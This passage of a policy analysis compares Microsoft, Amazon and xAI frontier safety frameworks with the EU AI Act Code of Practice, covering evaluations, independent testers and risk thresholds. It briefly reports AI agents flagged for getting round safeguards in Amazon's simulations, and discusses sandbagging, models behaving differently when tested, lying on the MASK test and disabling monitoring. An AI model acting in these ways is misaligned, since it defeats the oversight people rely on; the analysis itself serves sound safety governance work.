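However, the screening covered fewer models. It was automatic only for those whose pre-training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the total at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Act's presumption would apply to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but Microsoft would screen it only if a team was optimising it for frontier capabilities or the company expected it to have them. Those conditions might cover most such models in practice, so the higher threshold may matter less than it seems to. But they depend on Microsoft's own expectations, and one use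 of a compute threshold is to identify models that could be more capable than their developers expect.

The bigger gap comes after screening, because Microsoft promised deeper tests only for a model with "frontier capabilities", which it defined as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or results beyond the frontier in most of them. A model that equalled its best competitor on all six would not qualify, whereas the Code requires a full assessment of every covered model before release. General benchmarks could also miss a narrow danger if a model trained on unusually good virology data improved at little else. Screening does save effort on the many Microsoft models built for speed and efficiency, and Microsoft intended to move towards direct tests of the dangerous capabilities as evaluation methods matured.

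Microsoft made strong promises for models that reached the deeper round. Testers would fine-tune the model, improve its prompts, connect it to useful tools and try setups with several agents. They would also extrapolate from their own resources to those of the attackers in Microsoft's threat models. This is very close to the Code's rule on matching attackers. Microsoft did not mention sandbagging, but fine-tuning is one of the techniques the Code suggests for countering it. Each evaluation would come with a statement of how robust the method was and any doubts about its validity.

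Microsoft also promised to consider factors outside the model, including how much help people could already get from freely downloadable models, though it did not describe how it would collect that information. It would test a model again after adding safeguards, but did not say that the second test would include attacks on those safeguards. It set no minimum time for testers.

### Amazon's promises

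Amazon would run two kinds of evaluation on every frontier model before deployment. A "maximal capability evaluation" would find the outer limit of what the model could do, and a "safeguards evaluation" would then check whether the protections were adequate. Senior leaders would review the safeguards results before deciding on release. The safeguards were meant partly to stop malicious actors from reliably bringing out a dangerous capability, so the safeguards evaluation directly addresses the Code's concern about attack.

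Amazon planned to combine public and private benchmarks, red teaming (adversarial testing by experts) and uplift studies. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model, so they can show whether it helps novices. Amazon accepted that a single evaluation would rarely be enough.

Amazon's testing commitments lacked detail. Searching for a model's outer limits implies serious elicitation, but Amazon did not say whether testers would fine-tune the model, remove its refusals or match an attacker's resources. It promised tests during training, before deployment and before major updates, but did not define more exact trigger points. It named specialist firms and academics as testers but did not specify the minimum time or resources they would get.

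### What Amazon's published evaluations show

Two papers by Amazon staff show how the company carried out these promises. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025) covers what was then Amazon's most capable model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) covers a newer reasoning model. Both papers concluded that the model stayed below all three of Amazon's thresholds and was safe to release.

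The scores below, in per cent, come from the 2026 paper, which also included the older Nova Pro.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP, chemistry | The same, for chemistry | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA | Choose the right fix for a faulty laboratory procedure | 34 | 48 | 49 |
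| BioLP-bench | Find the mistake in a procedure, in its own words | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| VCT | Solve practical problems in virology | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Cybench | Solve hacking challenges without guidance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

Expert virologists average 22.1 per cent on VCT, even with internet access, so the two newer models beat them. Outscoring experts does not put either model over Amazon's CBRN threshold, which concerns whether a non-expert could reliably make and deploy a weapon. Benchmarks can't establish that, so Amazon also needed tests with people.

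Those tests were limited for Nova Premier. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, gave the model 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each answer. Krishna and colleagues report that the model refused 17 per cent of the prompts, partly deflected another 18 per cent, and answered the remaining 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as ones the model should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability necessary, but not sufficient, to cross the threshold for biological threats.

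This is fairly weak support for concluding that the model is safe. The refusals often failed and the answers were mostly accurate, so that conclusion depends on how much a novice could do with incomplete answers. The biology study did not measure this, because it did not compare people working with the model to people working without it.

The cyber tests were supposed to help establish the model's maximum ability, but Amazon's content filters were running during them. In one challenge, the model outlined an attack and the filters stopped it before it could write the final code. Krishna and colleagues suggest that other failures reflected the model's cautious training more than a lack of knowledge. If so, an attacker who removed the safeguards might do better than the scores indicate.

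Amazon also scored the share of challenges that the model solved in a single response, but a real attacker can keep trying. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent.

For automated AI research, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, and METR reviewed the transcripts of six tasks. METR found that every solution either did not work or performed much worse than the reference solution, and it judged that modest extra elicitation would probably not change this result. Amazon also ran simulations in which groups of agents worked on research goals while automated judges looked for unsafe behaviour, such as getting round safeguards. The judges flagged 32.2 per cent of Nova Premier agents and 17.4 per cent of Nova Pro agents. After review,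 Amazon decided that none of the behaviour crossed its thresholds. METR noticed that filters had been active in these simulations and recommended repeating some of them without filters to rule out sandbagging.

The study of Nova 2.0 Lite was considerably stronger. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. Krishna and colleagues report that the model remained below the overall CBRN threshold but gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning radiological attacks. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring. The finding doesn't show what Grok can do, but it weakens xAI's general argument that controls on nuclear material make such help harmless.

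The cyber tests were also more realistic. Amazon connected the model to a purpose-built hacking agent and tested it on simulated corporate networks, using private challenges whose solutions the model could not have seen. It tested the model alone, with extra information, and as an assistant to a human. The paper mentions only one improvement, a marginal one in cloud security. The Cybench result is weak evidence either way, because the benchmark has only 40 challenges and the rise from 2.5 to 10 per cent means solving four instead of one.

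METR again agreed that the model was below the threshold for automated research. It based this judgment mainly on transcripts and scores from Amazon, which also gave it information to help rule out severe under-elicitation. The 2026 paper has no results from the multi-agent simulations, although these were the closest thing to a loss-of-control test in the first study.

An evaluation under the Code would have added several things:

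- dedicated tests for loss of control and harmful manipulation;
- results from a version with as few safeguards as possible, which METR had recommended for some tests;
- a comparison between the fully elicited model and the protected one, including a test of the new radiological filters, for which the 2026 paper reports no results;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office could interpret the results for itself;
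- an estimate of the probability and severity of each harm.

The Code's duties did not yet apply in July 2025, and Amazon may have given the AI Office more information about Nova 2.0 Lite than it published. Even so, judging by the two papers, Amazon's testing seems to have been improving faster than its framework, which did not require a study as large as the one in the second paper.

### xAI's benchmarks

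For malicious use, xAI named VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench, all of which Amazon also ran on Nova 2.0 Lite. For loss of control, it said it "may use" tests such as the MASK honesty test and a sycophancy test. Outsiders can repeat public tests like these, and xAI promised to check regularly whether they were still adequate. Both points count in xAI's favour under the Code's standards of rigour.

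But xAI's list of tests was thin for a full assessment. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions, and Nova Premier's 84 per cent on the biology part suggests that the test no longer separates strong models well. Microsoft's 70 per cent limit would have excluded a general benchmark with scores that high. None of xAI's tests measures whether a model helps a real person do something dangerous.

xAI had better evidence on cyberattacks. It cited outside assessments in which its models had to find several software flaws and exploit them in sequence, and in which they performed below a human professional. It did not name the assessors or describe what tools and how many attempts the models had.

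xAI's framework has no process for eliciting a model's full capabilities. xAI did not say whether it fine-tuned models, gave them tools or removed their refusals before testing. It did recognise that a model might notice a test and behave differently, and it was working on more natural test environments. xAI was open about this unsolved problem, but the Code would also require it to use the best techniques available in the meantime.

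xAI was more specific about attacks on safeguards, and said that it continually tested its models against jailbreaks and attempts to hijack applications built on Grok. Its numerical limit for biology and chemistry, however, depended on how often a model answered forbidden questions, and xAI did not say whether it measured this under attack. A low answer rate for polite requests would give little reassurance about a determined attacker. xAI also set no schedule for its tests.

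### From test scores to estimates of risk

A test score alone doesn't determine risk, which also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how severe it would be. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of building a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If ten people try each year, about one would succeed per century, but if a thousand try, about one would succeed per year. The Code separates modelling from estimation because a company needs to understand how the harm would happen before it can say how likely it is.

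xAI was the strongest of the three on modelling. xAI described the development of a biological weapon as a cycle of planning, design, building and testing, and used the five critical steps in biological and chemical misuse to decide where its filters should intervene. All three only partly met the duty, because xAI had no such steps for cyberattacks, and Microsoft and Amazon mentioned threat modelling without setting out the pathways to harm.

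Only Microsoft came close to estimating risk as the Code requires. Its ratings ran from low to critical, and the Code accepts a verbal score such as "moderate" as an estimate. But Microsoft defined its levels by what a model could do, with outside factors informing the rating, and it did not promise to estimate the probability of the resulting harm. It assessed severity and likelihood when choosing which risks to track, but that is different from estimating the risk of a particular model. Amazon checked only whether a model had crossed a threshold. xAI gave a general assurance about radiological and nuclear risk and did not estimate its other risks.

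Some objections to estimates are reasonable. Nobody has good data on AI-assisted pandemics, so a precise percentage might look more scientific than it is. xAI argued that the range of possible uses makes AI harder to model than, for example, aerospace engineering. The whole industry struggles with risk analysis and evaluation, for which Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies in their study a median score of 17 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 39 per cent, the lowest such ceiling in the study's four areas. The researchers suggest that the necessary methods may still be under development.

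These objections apply mainly to precise numbers, which the Code does not require. Even an estimate in words would let a regulator ask why the company thought a harm unlikely or severe. Otherwise, a company can report a reassuring test score without saying how much risk it thinks remains.

### Watching the model after release

Under Measure 3.5, monitoring should help a company notice when a risk may have become unacceptable or when its Model Report needs an update. Microsoft had the broadest plan. It promised to watch for abuse, take reports from customers and outsiders, release novel models in phases, study how people used them, and repeat its deeper tests at least every six months. Amazon had procedures for responding to safety incidents and rewards for people who found security flaws. Its threat teams were developing ways to track advanced attackers.

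xAI's monitoring of Grok on X can reveal problems quickly, but people planning an attack are unlikely to discuss it with a chatbot in public. xAI itself noted that the private nature of most AI use makes reports from third parties less useful.

All three frameworks only partly met the duty because none offered the access it requires for outside researchers. A signatory must give enough independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

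### What the 2026 versions added

Microsoft dropped the 10^26 trigger in February 2026 and now screens any model subject to frontier rules in laws such as the AI Act, which closes the gap in coverage. It also screens models after fine-tuning that used more than a third of the original model's compute, and has added a screening stage after post-training. Its new risk models cover attackers, technical bottlenecks, and the likelihood and severity of scenarios, so Microsoft has moved much closer to the Code on both modelling and estimation.

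Microsoft still runs deeper tests only on models that show frontier capabilities. It also stopped promising to repeat these tests every six months, and will do so only after material changes to a model's risk profile. This is compatible with the Code, which allows companies to reuse assessments that are still appropriate, but regular repetition could have caught new ways of using an unchanged model.

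xAI took longer to change its text. xAI kept the same benchmarks and critical steps in December 2025, five months after the final Code. The version of June 2026 then adopted all five parts of Commitment 3, often in the Code's own words. xAI now promises estimates of probability and severity, a full assessment at least once a year, and monitoring after release. It says that it "may" run smaller tests at trigger points, such as a new version or a serious incident.

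The June text still does not mention elicitation or free access for outside evaluators. It covers more of the Code's duties than the 2025 version but no longer names benchmarks, so outsiders cannot tell which tests xAI runs or judge how hard they are.

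## Would their outside reviews count as independent evaluation?

In 2025 Microsoft, Amazon and xAI used outside help in their safety work, but none promised the independent evaluation that the Code makes the default. Microsoft involved outside experts when it thought this appropriate, Amazon hired testing firms, and xAI took advice from biosecurity specialists and cited unnamed assessors on cyberattacks. The companies have since disclosed more outside testing than their frameworks require.

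### What the Code requires

Before release, a company must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. Appendix 3.5, in the European Commission's text of the Code, sets requirements for both the evaluators and the company. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and sound information security. The company must give them access, time and resources to the same standard as its own testing teams. That access can include a view of the model's internal activity. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

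Measure 3.5 requires a company to give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards and to any chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The company must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. It may not train on the tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. Evaluators lose this protection against retaliation if, for example, they deliberately disrupt the service or use their findings to make threats. The company can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

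Appendix 4.5 covers security. A company whose own experts cannot judge whether its defences work must get regular independent reviews of them.

### Advice, paid testing and independence

The Code calls an evaluator independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom.

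Payment probably does not disqualify a tester, since few specialist firms could work for nothing and the Code calls for companies to provide evaluators with resources. But the Code sets no limit on the share of a tester's income that can come from the company it evaluates. A firm that earns 60 per cent of its revenue from Amazon would have a strong reason to avoid reporting bad news, unlike one that earns 2 per cent and could carry on without the contract. Even when the fee is small, the client can have too much control if it picks the questions, edits the report and decides whether anyone else sees it.

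Advice differs from both paid testing and independent evaluation, because an adviser can improve a framework without examining any model. Amazon thanked METR for feedback on its framework, but this does not mean METR judged a model safe.

OpenAI describes its independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods and reach their own conclusions about a capability. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of areas including autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. This is OpenAI's account of its own practice, but it is a useful standard for judging the three frameworks, none of which promised to let outsiders choose their methods.

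### What the 2025 frameworks promised

| Duty | Microsoft, February 2025 | Amazon, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation before release | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Free access for evaluators after release | Not met in the text | Not met in the text | Partly met |
| Outside security reviews, where needed | Partly met | Partly met | Not met in the text |

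Microsoft said its deeper tests would involve qualified outside experts "as appropriate", if they met its security standards, but it did not say they had to be independent. It also reserved the deeper tests for models that went beyond the existing frontier, so it could follow its framework and still put a model covered by Article 55 on the market without any outsider testing it. For models rated high-risk, it would use third parties "where appropriate" to simulate attackers trying to steal the weights.

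Amazon was firmer, stating outright that outside vendors, specialist firms and academics tested its models, but it did not say who chose the tests or who could publish the results. Its account could describe either a fully independent evaluator or a contractor following Amazon's instructions.

On security, Amazon cited a third-party design review of Nitro, the system that isolates computers in its cloud. A review of one component falls short of the Code's regular reviews, but Amazon and Microsoft both have large security teams, so they may seldom need outside reviews under Appendix 4.5. This is harder to assume of xAI, which promised no outside security review.

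xAI named the most outside partners. Besides SecureBio and RAND, the American standards agency NIST and the research consortium EBRC helped it to identify the critical steps in biological and chemical misuse. SecureBio also helped to build the set of questions behind xAI's deployment limit for those weapons. This was expert advice on designing safeguards and a test, and the framework did not give these partners a say in whether a model passed. The third-party cyber assessments come closer to Appendix 3.5, because outsiders examined xAI's models, but xAI did not promise to repeat them.

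xAI also said that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. That could help them to check its reasoning, but they can't test a model by reading about it. Another passage mattered more. xAI said that it might let its models answer dangerous requests from trusted third-party safety auditors. Such access would resemble the version with fewest safeguards in Measure 3.5, though xAI would choose the auditors, and it set no published criteria and gave them no right to publish.

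### When can a company do without outsiders?

One of the two exceptions in Appendix 3.5 is for a company that looked for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The company must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code also gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for testing, so a search and tests of those lengths would take eight weeks in total. A company that starts looking in launch week has not searched early. A failed search also does not excuse a company from offering access after release.

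The other exception is for a "similarly safe or safer model", which also frees a company from the access duty in Measure 3.5. The company needs a reference model that was on the market before the Code's publication, or that has been through the full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. It must know the reference model well, and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. It then shows, for the risk in question, that:

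- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from negligible error or small gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- no other known difference, such as access to new tools or weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

Amazon cannot exempt a Nova model from independent evaluation just by showing that it is weaker than OpenAI's latest, because a company must also have sufficient knowledge of the model it uses as a reference. The Code presumes such knowledge only for the company's own models and for models on which it has everything a full assessment would require, including the parameters. Microsoft might be able to use an OpenAI model as its reference if their partnership gives it that much information. An openly downloadable model might also serve, but a company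 cannot learn everything about how the developer built it from public weights.

In practice, then, companies will mostly compare new models with their own older ones. The percentage scores below come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Benchmark | Grok 4 → Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 → Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55 → 54 | 65.5 → 67.4 |
| WMDP, biology | 87 → 91 | 90.9 → 90.0 |
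| WMDP, chemistry | 83 → 90 | 87.3 → 85.3 |
| WMDP, cyber | 79 → 91 | 83.2 → 90.1 |
| Cybench | 43 → 53 | – |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | – | 35.2 → 39.8 |

The biology scores change little, and xAI called the biological gains in Grok 4.6 limited, so it might rely on the allowance for small increases. That argument would be weaker for cyberattacks, where every score rises, and weaker still for loss of control, since xAI advertised the model as its most capable and as more autonomous than its predecessors. Grok 4.5 also came out after the Code, so it could serve as a reference only after a full assessment and a Model Report.

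Amazon's case shows why benchmarks alone are not enough to show that a model is similarly safe to a reference model. Nova Premier was on sale before July 2025, so it is old enough to be a reference model, and Nova 2.0 Lite had about the same biology scores. But Amazon would have to explain the newer model's help with radiological attacks before calling it similarly safe for CBRN as a whole.

Microsoft may have had no suitable reference model of its own in 2025, because MAI-1-preview entered public testing after the Code was published. The exception will probably be most useful for cheaper or smaller versions of a model the company has already assessed. A company's new flagship will seldom qualify, even if it is well behind other companies' best models.

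### Security, secrecy and the shortage of evaluators

Companies have good reasons for caution, because a model version without safeguards is dangerous in the wrong hands and each person given deep access adds to the risk of a leak. xAI reserved the right to redact publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that includes Amazon and Microsoft, argues that outside assessments complement internal ones but cannot replace them, partly because internal teams know their own systems well.

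The Code already accommodates much of this. Outside testing supplements internal testing, and evaluators must have security procedures and, where necessary, sign confidentiality agreements. After a model's release, they can work at the company's premises or on hardware it supplies, so they can have access to the model without possessing its weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, drew on three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all, some from frontier labs. It recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, and proposes shared tiers of access: black-box, grey-box and white-box. A black-box tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box tester can also examine its internal workings.

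The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors and for credible oversight of them. It also suggests graded assurance levels, so that readers know what an audit can and cannot establish. Testers who understand both frontier models and subjects such as nerve agents are scarce, and some may depend on a handful of AI companies for most of their work. But scarcity justifies an exception only after a real search for evaluators, and none of the three frameworks described one.

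### Who decides in the 2026 frameworks?

In February 2026 Microsoft replaced "as appropriate" with a fuller description of its outside reviews. It now says it engages qualified third parties in ways suited to a model's risk profile. Some test the model through an API, and others review tests Microsoft has run. Internal experts independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve outsiders, and Microsoft discloses the outsiders' role "where applicable".

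Taking the decision away from the development team is an improvement, because its members may want a quick launch. But Microsoft employees still make it, whereas the Code requires outside evaluation unless one of the two exceptions applies. A review of Microsoft's own tests also falls short of Appendix 3.5, because a reviewer may spot a badly scored test but will not discover what the model does in a test nobody ran. Outsiders also still come in only at the deeper stage, which many models will never reach. Microsoft therefore still only partly meets the duty, and it has not added the access after release.

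xAI's text went backwards. In 2025 it said that it worked with government bodies, non-profits, testing firms and academics to find the critical steps in misuse. The version of June 2026 keeps the sentence about finding those steps but drops the outside partners. xAI mentions red-teaming by human experts, without saying that they come from outside, and still offers evaluators no access after release. Both duties are now **not met in the text**. On security there is some progress, since xAI cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside auditors check whether a company's general security controls worked over a period of time.

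### The outside tests they have disclosed

xAI has done more than its framework promises. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the same third-party result on cyberattacks as the framework of that date. The card also states that xAI did not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, so the assessments behind the framework's verdict on those risks apparently did not include capability tests of Grok 4.

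In April 2026, xAI gave unnamed evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20. Some tested its refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and others looked for deception and scheming. The model card does not report what they found, and all its scores for dangerous capabilities come from xAI's own tests. Because the evaluators are unnamed, the public cannot judge their independence. In a Model Report, xAI would have to explain to the AI Office why it chose them and include any available reports from them, subject to confidentiality.

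xAI disclosed less about its next release, Grok 4.5. According to the trade site Forkast, the model came out without a model card, and the only performance figures at that point were xAI's own.

In August 2026 xAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted configuration of Grok 4.6, and it says they corroborated its internal cyber results. This is the nearest any of the three companies has come to the access the Code describes, although the evaluators are again anonymous and the card contains none of their figures. xAI thanks 14 evaluation partners by name, but most measured how useful the model is for coding, office work or engineering. Only Scale AI, which tested whether the model refuses radiological and nuclear requests, appears in the card's safety sections. xAI also credits Cursor, which had helped develop the model, with running a coding benchmark that Grok 4.6 topped. That is harmless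 in a coding comparison, but a safety evaluator with the same ties would not meet the Code's definition of independence.

LatchBio's September test of Grok 4.6 is the best example of what outsiders can add. It used 46 biological tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard, for instance in mislabelled files. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that the model refused 59.2 per cent of them and completed 64.8 per cent of the routine tasks. No other model tested scored above 50 per cent on both. In xAI's own test, Grok 4.6 had refused 100 per cent of dangerous biological requests. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but in LatchBio's harder one the model did not refuse about two in five of the disguised hazards. LatchBio published its own methods and scores. xAI does not say whether it paid for the work or provided a version with fewer safeguards.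 It promises more third-party evaluations in a blog post, but not in its framework.

Amazon has been the most open about who tested its models. Its two Nova papers name Nemesys Insights and METR and report their conclusions, including unwelcome ones. METR worked mainly from Amazon's own material, so its part was closer to a review than to a full independent evaluation.

Microsoft has disclosed more about its partnerships than about their results. SecurityBrief reports that the company has worked on evaluation methods with government AI institutes in Singapore, Australia, the UK and the US, and has formed an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities. This work may improve tests and train more people to run them, but it does not show that an outsider has evaluated a particular Microsoft model.

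A more direct check may come from the American government. In May 2026 Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before deployment (Burg, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*). The agency does not depend on the companies for its income, so it could well count as independent under the Code. The companies would still need qualified evaluators for any systemic risk that the agency did not test. Harmful manipulation is the most likely gap, because the announcement emphasised security.

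## Did they say how much risk was too much?

Each company set some form of risk limit in 2025, but none did everything Commitment 4 requires. Microsoft came closest, with a four-step scale for each dangerous capability and a promise to pause development as well as release. Amazon set one threshold per risk, and xAI set two numerical limits on how its models behaved once safeguards were in place. No company specified its margin for error or forecast when a model would reach the next level of risk.

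### From test results to a decision

A signatory has to write down its acceptance criteria and then apply them to each model. In the European Commission's text of the Code, this involves five steps:

1. For each systemic risk, the company defines risk tiers that it can measure. It must base them on what the model can do, and may add the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable measures. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached.
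2. It explains how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the model's overall risk.
3. It justifies that method, showing why it keeps the risks acceptable.
4. It applies the criteria with a safety margin. The margin allows for abilities that improve after the test, tests that understate the model, and safeguards that people get around.
5. It proceeds with development, release and use only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it withholds, restricts or withdraws the model as necessary, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

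A company may use other criteria for a risk that tiers do not suit, unless it is one of the four specified risks. Under Measure 1.1, the company also estimates, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

The Code lets each company set its own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. The company must then defend that decision in its Model Report, explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used, and what would make the argument fail. A company with lenient criteria could get through all five steps unless the AI Office rejected its justification.

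The verdicts below cover only the risks that each company tracked. None of the three set any criterion for harmful manipulation.

| Duty | Microsoft, February 2025 | Amazon, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable tiers based on capability | Partly met | Partly met | Not met in the text |
| A tier not yet reached | **Met** | Partly met | Not met in the text |
| Justification of the criteria | Partly met | Partly met | Not met in the text |
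| Safety margin | Partly met | Not met in the text | Not met in the text |
| Judgement of overall risk | Partly met | Not met in the text | Not met in the text |
| Proceeding only if risk is acceptable | **Met** | Partly met | Partly met |
| Forecast of the next tier | Not met in the text | Not met in the text | Not met in the text |

### Where the lines lay

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two kinds of threshold that companies use in sequence. A capability threshold marks the point at which a model could enable extreme harm if the company released it without more safeguards. The company then uses a deployment threshold to decide whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Microsoft and Amazon had both kinds in some form, while xAI had only deployment thresholds.

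| Risk | Microsoft required more safeguards from | Amazon required safeguards from | xAI's limit for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Meaningful help to an expert with a novel weapon, or to someone with a general science education with a known one | Expert-level teaching that lets a non-expert reliably make and deploy a weapon | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries |
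| Cyberattacks | Meaningful help to a low-to-medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive attacks | Help that lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | None |
| Autonomy or loss of control | Several days of general work done alone, or nearly all coding tasks at expert level | Full automation of research on frontier models that pose severe risks | Lies on fewer than 1 in 2 MASK questions |

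Microsoft's thresholds were generally lower than Amazon's, so it would require extra safeguards for less capable models. For example, if a model gave an experienced virologist substantial help in creating a new pathogen but was little use to a beginner, Microsoft would rate it high, the level at which it requires more safeguards. The same model would not cross Amazon's threshold, which concerned non-experts. For automated research, Amazon's threshold was close to Microsoft's critical level, one step above high.

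Amazon's wording was the more typical. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), most published biosafety thresholds depend, with slight variations, on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats.

### Microsoft's four levels

Microsoft's scale for autonomy was the easiest to measure, because a tester can time people on a set of tasks and then see which ones the model completes. A model at the low level could handle software tasks that take a person less than an hour. One at the medium level could handle tasks that take a few hours, but needed help with complex errors. A model at the high level could do several days' work, and one at the critical level could cheaply automate all AI research and development.

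Microsoft's risk levels for weapons and cyberattacks depended on whether a model gave "meaningful uplift", but Microsoft did not say how much that was. If 12 out of 100 novices completed a step towards a weapon with the model's help and 8 out of 100 completed it without, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful. Amazon did not say how much uplift was "material" either, although it pointed out that controlled trials can measure it. Microsoft defended qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science of evaluation is young. That is reasonable, but a risk level described in words can still be measurable if the company specifies which test results would put a model at that level.

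After adding safeguards, Microsoft would test the model again and release it only if every capability was rated low or medium. For CBRN, a model could be rated medium if it gave an expert with a doctorate some help in developing a known weapon. Microsoft may have thought this acceptable because such an expert could develop the weapon without the model, but it did not give a reason, which the Code would require.

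The second rating, made after safeguards were added, also measured something slightly different from the first. Microsoft's low level for CBRN included any model that "does not respond" to questions about subjects such as nerve agents. A refusal filter could therefore move a model from high to low without removing any of its knowledge. The lower rating fairly describes the product customers use, as long as the filter works. Microsoft also kept the earlier rating and used it to decide how well to protect the weights, so that protection still reflected what the model could do if someone stole it.

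### Amazon's single thresholds

Amazon's design passed the "not yet reached" test only while every model stayed below the threshold, because the framework set no higher tier for any risk. Suppose one model can help a beginner make a known chemical weapon, and its successor can also help a beginner make a pathogen worse than any in nature. Both have crossed the CBRN threshold. The framework required "appropriate" safeguards for both, but it did not indicate that the second model needed much stronger ones or require a new decision when that model arrived. To comply with the Code, Amazon would have to add a higher tier before releasing the first model.

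A single threshold also gives little guidance on models that fall below it. Amazon sensibly strengthened the filters on Nova 2.0 Lite, a model below the CBRN threshold, but that decision depended on the judgement of the people involved because the framework had no lower tier that required it. Adding tiers need not be hard, since the Frontier Model Forum describes incremental thresholds, such as medium, high and critical, that rise with how much help a model provides.

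Amazon and Microsoft both compared the help a model gives with what people could already get elsewhere. This avoids counting information available in any library, but the baseline can rise with each new model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this danger "risk creep". If five models in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10 per cent over the previous one, each increase may be too small to count as a material change, but together they raise it by 61 per cent (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61).

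Anthropic avoids some of this by using a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. The Forum objects that fixed baselines could hold back a careful company while others proceed with weaker safeguards. The Code does not require either kind of baseline, so a signatory would have to defend its baseline as part of its justification.

### What xAI's two numbers measured

xAI's limits produced a plain pass or fail. A system could go out if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK. xAI planned to add more limits, but did not explain why it had chosen these two values.

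Both numbers describe behaviour after safeguards. Two models might each answer 4 per cent of restricted queries, even though one has a school pupil's knowledge of chemistry and the other an expert's. Both would pass, but the second would be far more dangerous if someone got round the filters. The Code bases tiers on capability so that a company knows what its model could do without the safeguards.

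xAI did measure capability, with the safeguards removed. In its card for Grok 4, xAI reported that the model scored 47 per cent on BioLP-bench, against 38 per cent for human experts, and beat them by a wider margin on VCT. It said that it had added filters for biological weapons because of the model's strong abilities. So a capability result did lead to a safeguard, but no threshold in the framework had told xAI when to act.

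xAI's approach to cyberattacks was similar. xAI relied on its basic refusal policy because its models were still less capable than a human professional. That comparison works somewhat like a tier, but xAI did not say what it would do once a model became more capable than a professional.

Two weeks after the framework came out, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the MASK limit more sharply, saying that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That goes a little far, since a model that lies under pressure is harder to supervise, and the Code allows companies to add such tendencies to their tiers. But a model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and still pass. MASK is designed to give models a reason to lie, so the rate in ordinary conversation may be much lower. Even so, an honesty score cannot show whether a model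 can copy itself to another server or disable its monitoring.

### What a safety margin would change

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model answers 45 out of 1,000 restricted queries. That is 4.5 per cent, so it passes xAI's limit of 5 per cent. But another 1,000 queries of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. The usual approximation for the uncertainty is:

- standard error = √(0.045 × 0.955 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.66 percentage points;
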